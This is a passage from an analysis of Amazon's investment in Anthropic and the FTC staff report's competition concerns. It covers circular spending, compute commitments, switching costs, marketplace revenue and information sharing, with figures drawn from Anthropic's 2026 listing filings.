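The table probably overstates the benefit. Anthropic had been an AWS customer since 2021 and would have bought some of this compute without the investment. And if AWS was short of chips, it could have rented the same ones to another customer at a similar profit. Being able to rent the chips to others also limits the cloud provider's risk. One provider told its managers that it could resell the capacity or use it internally if its partner defaulted.

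Circular spending makes the size of the investment a poor measure of how much money Anthropic could spend freely. It is not necessarily improper, and staff did not suggest that it was. AWS supplied a real service that Anthropic needed. The sums have since become much larger. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion on AWS through April 2036.

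### Were the investment and the cloud deal separate?

At least one cloud provider had publicly claimed that its investment and its partner's cloud commitment were separate deals handled by different teams. FTC staff, who did not name the provider, wrote that internal documents suggested multiple respondents might see the two as linked. One cloud provider's list of strategic reasons for its partnership began with the opportunity for a large cloud commitment.

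Both accounts could be true, since two teams can negotiate separate contracts while senior executives approve the investment because of the cloud sales it will bring. The documents are good evidence of motive, but staff did not publish a clause that made one deal conditional on the other. The documents also may not concern Amazon, because "multiple respondents" could mean any two of the five companies.

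In Amazon's case, the company's announcements are better evidence. In September 2023 it presented the investment, the cloud commitment, the chip work and the distribution of Claude as parts of one collaboration. For its later investments, the contracts themselves appear to make this link. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reported that Amazon releases money when milestones are met, and these are apparently measured in computing capacity. Anthropic blacked out the figures in the published agreements.

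## The concerns raised in the US report and what has happened since

FTC staff ended their analysis with three "areas to watch": other companies' access to compute and talent, the cost to an AI developer of switching cloud provider, and the cloud provider's access to its partner's sensitive information. They presented these as possible effects and did not claim to have found harm. They wrote that an authority would also need evidence from other companies in the market to measure the effect on competition, and this study had gathered documents only from the partners. Much more is public now, because Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 and had to disclose its finances and main contracts.

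### The commissioners' disagreement

The commissioners voted 5–0 to let staff issue the report. In the FTC's announcement, Lina Khan said the report showed that these deals can "create lock-in", leave start-ups short of what they need to build AI, and expose sensitive information. The staff were more cautious and mostly wrote that the partnerships "could" or "might" have these effects.

Ferguson voted to publish because the report explained how the partnerships worked, but he dissented from Section 5, which contains the areas to watch. The study had taken less than a year and covered only three partnerships. He accepted that a fast-moving industry might justify a quick study, but thought this one could not support broad conclusions about the future. He wrote that readers should skip the section or read it with "tremendous skepticism". But he also thought AI might be the biggest challenge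 yet to the dominance of large technology firms, and wanted the FTC to make sure that those firms did not weaken that challenge by controlling AI developers.

In a separate statement, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2025), Holyoak said the report "leaves no doubt" about the significant roles of Google, Amazon and Microsoft in shaping AI markets. She also suggested that future work examine whether contracts between cloud providers and AI developers might include terms that restrict free speech in consumer products.

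Section 5 of the staff report does not prove anything about competition, as the staff had already acknowledged and Ferguson pointed out. It is still useful as a list of things to check once better data is available.

Ferguson became the FTC's chair later that month. In March 2025, in its case over Google's search monopoly, the Justice Department dropped its demand that Google sell its stake in Anthropic.

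### How the partnership has grown

| | At the end of 2024 | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's investment | $8 billion agreed, about $5.3 billion paid | $18 billion paid by June, up to $15 billion more available |
| Value of the holding in Amazon's accounts | $13.8 billion | $238.7 billion in September |
| Anthropic's known commitment to AWS | $4 billion over five years | At least $110 billion over ten years |
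| Anthropic's sales through cloud marketplaces | 32% of revenue in 2024 | 44% of revenue from January to September |

Amazon finished paying for its $8 billion of convertible notes in 2025. It then bought $10 billion of non-voting preferred stock in the second quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes, which cited Amazon's quarterly filing. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that the remaining $15 billion is in a financing facility that becomes available as Amazon meets milestones for delivering compute. The facility expires 30 months after the listing, so it would expire in May 2029.

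The value of Amazon's holding depends partly on judgement. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, found from the two companies' accounts that Amazon valued its Anthropic notes at $146.2 billion on 30 September, while Anthropic valued the same notes at $130.5 billion. Gains on the holding still have a large effect on Amazon's results. Amazon's *Net sales increased 20% year-over-year* (2026) reports $53.4 billion of non-operating income in the second quarter, primarily from Anthropic, compared with $27.5 billion of operating income from all of Amazon's businesses.

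A filing made shortly before the listing projected that Amazon would own 14.7% of Anthropic's capital stock afterwards and Google 13.7%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). But Cape Fear Advisors and Rijo report a 12% cap on Amazon's stake. It is unclear how to reconcile the two figures, though the cap may apply only to some of the securities that the projection counts.

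Amazon's shares do not let it choose directors. It holds non-voting stock, and the Class N shares that Anthropic created for strategic partners also have no votes, except where the law requires them. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, generally elects a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on the other directors. GeekWire reported that Amazon had no board seat after its second $4 billion investment.

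Amazon and Google's lack of votes also limits what the public learns about them. Cape Fear Advisors points out that the filing omits both companies from its sections on principal holders and related parties because it defines those categories by voting securities.

### Compute for other developers

AWS rents compute to many AI developers, and Amazon owns part of one of them, Anthropic. FTC staff thought that a cloud provider in this position might limit other developers' access to compute. They also thought that rival cloud providers might lose the sales they need to grow if a partnership stops a large developer from buying from them.

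Amazon would have to weigh any benefit to Anthropic against the business it turned away. If AWS could earn a profit of $100 million from one of Anthropic's competitors, Anthropic's value would have to rise by about $680 million for Amazon's 14.7% stake to make up for losing that customer. (This ignores any extra compute that Anthropic might buy from AWS.) Amazon would rarely gain from such a refusal when it had chips to spare. But in a shortage it could rent the same chips to someone else and lose very little, so even a small benefit to Anthropic might make the refusal worthwhile.

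The staff had good evidence of a shortage. Amazon told investors in October 2024 that nearly everyone had less AI capacity than demand, mainly because of a lack of chips. An unnamed cloud provider complained internally that "a few large customers who are getting steep discounts" were using a disproportionate share of its scarce chips. In 2023, a provider wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed short bursts of capacity but could not commit to long contracts. Staff did not know whether this had changed.

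None of this shows that cloud providers favoured the developers they had invested in, since a provider with no such investments would also prefer customers who sign large, long contracts. Staff said the risk would depend on what alternatives developers had and how strongly cloud providers competed.

Compute was still scarce in late 2026. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reported that Amazon expected capital spending of $220 billion that year, up from $128 billion in 2025. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said customers were taking new AI capacity almost as fast as Amazon installed it.

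However, Amazon has not kept that capacity for Anthropic alone. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $248 billion of compute contracts between Amazon and the two AI developers. Anthropic's commitment is $110 billion, which leaves about $138 billion for OpenAI, one of its main competitors. The total includes some maximum amounts that the customer may never spend, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that Amazon is depriving Anthropic's rivals of compute.

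Smaller developers have more reason to worry. AWS had $578 billion of unfulfilled orders, according to 鲍's *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (2026), a Chinese account of Amazon's October earnings call. The contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic are equivalent to about 43% of that sum. Start-ups have to compete with these two customers for capacity, though they would have to do so even if Amazon owned no part of Anthropic.

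### Talent

The concern about talent is that a few large firms could end up employing most of the people who know how to build advanced models. FTC staff called this an open question. They quoted companies saying such people are rare, and pointed to start-up leaders who had moved to large firms. Adept's former chief executive, for example, took charge of one of Amazon's AI units after the companies' 2024 deal.

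The Adept case is weak evidence about Amazon and Anthropic, because Adept's leader left to work for Amazon, whereas Anthropic kept its own management and staff. An investment that helps a developer pay its researchers may keep them from joining a larger company. The US report's finding that some employees worked inside the partner company is more relevant to the concern about sensitive information.

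### The cost of leaving AWS

FTC staff thought spending commitments could turn AI developers into long-term customers. A developer that needs both money and compute may accept a longer commitment than if it bought the compute separately. It may also have to stay with the same cloud provider to receive later investments, and it may have to pay egress fees to move its data out of the cloud. The staff did not know whether the developers could have obtained the money and compute without the other terms.

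Amazon's Trainium chips can make leaving AWS technically difficult, because a developer that leaves has to give them up. A trained model is essentially a very large set of numbers, which a company can copy to another data centre. The code that makes it run efficiently on a particular chip is harder to move. Developers run models on Trainium using AWS's Neuron software, which works only with Amazon's own AI chips. If Anthropic moved its models from Trainium to Nvidia or Google chips, its engineers would have to rewrite the code that interacts directly with the hardware.

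Staff cited OpenAI's switch to Microsoft's cloud, which the companies announced in July 2019, as an example of a slow move. OpenAI still appeared to be moving 17 months later, but the evidence for this is a short note attached to one change in OpenAI's public code. The note does not show how much the move cost or how much of it remained.

Anthropic's contractual commitment has since grown from $800 million a year to about $11 billion a year. It must spend at least $110 billion on AWS between May 2026 and April 2036. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes the minimum whether or not it uses the capacity, although it pays only as Amazon delivers. According to AIStockWire, Anthropic can end the contract if Amazon commits a material breach and fails to fix it.

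The new commitment is also about six times the amount Amazon had invested by June 2026. In 2023 the two sums were equal, and staff could describe the arrangement as circular spending. Amazon's investment now covers only a small part of the commitment, so Anthropic will have to pay most of it from sales or other funding.

But Anthropic has become less dependent on any one cloud provider. Sean lists these minimum commitments:

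| Cloud provider | Anthropic's minimum commitment |
|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion |

Anthropic has other large suppliers. Cape Fear Advisors found a commitment of about $11.6 billion to the cloud company Akamai. Rijo describes a $42 billion agreement under which the chip company Broadcom accepts notes in place of rent for computing equipment. Estimates of Anthropic's total compute commitments range from $671.5 billion (AIStockWire) to roughly $800 billion (the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). AWS's minimum is about 14% to 16% of these totals.

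So the partnership did not stop Anthropic from adding other suppliers, which was one of the staff's worries. Leaving AWS would be harder. A developer that already runs its models on several kinds of chip has less code to write when it moves work between them, but it would still owe Amazon the money and have to find a lot of spare capacity elsewhere during a shortage.

According to 鲍, Jassy said Amazon intended to offer its Trainium chips outside AWS, its cloud business, at the end of 2027. Anthropic might then be able to use Trainium in other data centres without rewriting its code, but its software would still depend on Amazon's chips.

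Anthropic is also tied to Amazon through its customers. Cloud marketplaces, the online stores through which AWS and its rivals sell software, brought in 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 and 47% in 2025. EconoTimes reported 48% for the first half of 2026 and later 44% for the first nine months. With the third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion that Mowshowitz cites, this implies that the share fell to about 40% in that quarter. These figures combine all the cloud providers' marketplaces, so Amazon's share is smaller. Still, the marketplace bills the customer and passes the money to Anthropic after taking a fee, so if Anthropic stopped selling through AWS, it would have to persuade those customers to buy Claude somewhere else.

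### What Amazon can learn from Anthropic

A cloud provider that also builds models could use what it learns from its partner to compete with that partner. For example, if Amazon learned that hospitals were buying a lot of Claude directly from Anthropic, it could design a version of its Nova models for hospitals, or offer them a discount on Bedrock, before other competitors noticed the demand.

FTC staff found that the partners exchanged technical information through regular emails and meetings. One respondent called employees who worked inside the partner company "the primary vehicle" for transferring technical knowledge. A cloud provider wrote that its partner "continues to feel competitive threat from" the provider, and another document described the risk of cloud providers "cloning" their partners' research. Staff removed the names, so it is unclear whether any of these examples concerns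 Amazon.

Cloud providers have good reasons to want some of this information. Before building data centres, AWS needs to know how much capacity Anthropic will use, and its engineers need technical details to fix faults. AWS also bills Bedrock customers, so it would see Claude's sales there under any distribution agreement. The staff acknowledged this but were more interested in information that a cloud provider would not normally have, such as a developer's direct sales or its revenue on a rival's cloud.

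Since its listing, Anthropic has had to publish its revenue, which makes some of the financial information less valuable. Customer details and research methods remain private. Anthropic said in its filing, quoted by EconoTimes, that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors".

Amazon's stake gives it only a limited incentive not to take business from Anthropic. Amazon has a claim on 14.7% of Anthropic's profits but all the profits from its own models, so it would gain about 85 cents for every dollar of profit that moved from Anthropic's Claude to its own Nova, before counting any lost compute sales or marketplace fees. Contractual limits on how Amazon may use the information probably protect Anthropic more than the shareholding does.

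### Did the investment increase competition?

The case for the partnership is that it helped create a strong competitor. Microsoft was funding OpenAI, and Google had its own models, data centres and chips. Anthropic needed money and compute to keep up, and Amazon supplied both. The trade group CCIA made the same case to the CMA in 2024.

Anthropic's growth since then supports the argument. It made $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes, and its November listing valued it at $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). It also competes with Amazon's own models. But nobody can know how Anthropic would have done without Amazon, since Google was also investing in it and other investors might have invested more.

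Amazon's money matters less to Anthropic now. Amazon contributed $5 billion to a funding round in May 2026 that raised $65 billion. Mowshowitz calculated in October that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. The following month, Anthropic received another $117.6 billion, before fees, from its public offering and a private sale of Class N shares (Anthropic, 2026). Amazon was not among the seven buyers in the private sale, who included Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

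Compute is harder to replace than money. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* reports that Anthropic underestimated demand for its products in 2026 and had to scramble for capacity from SpaceX, Google and others.
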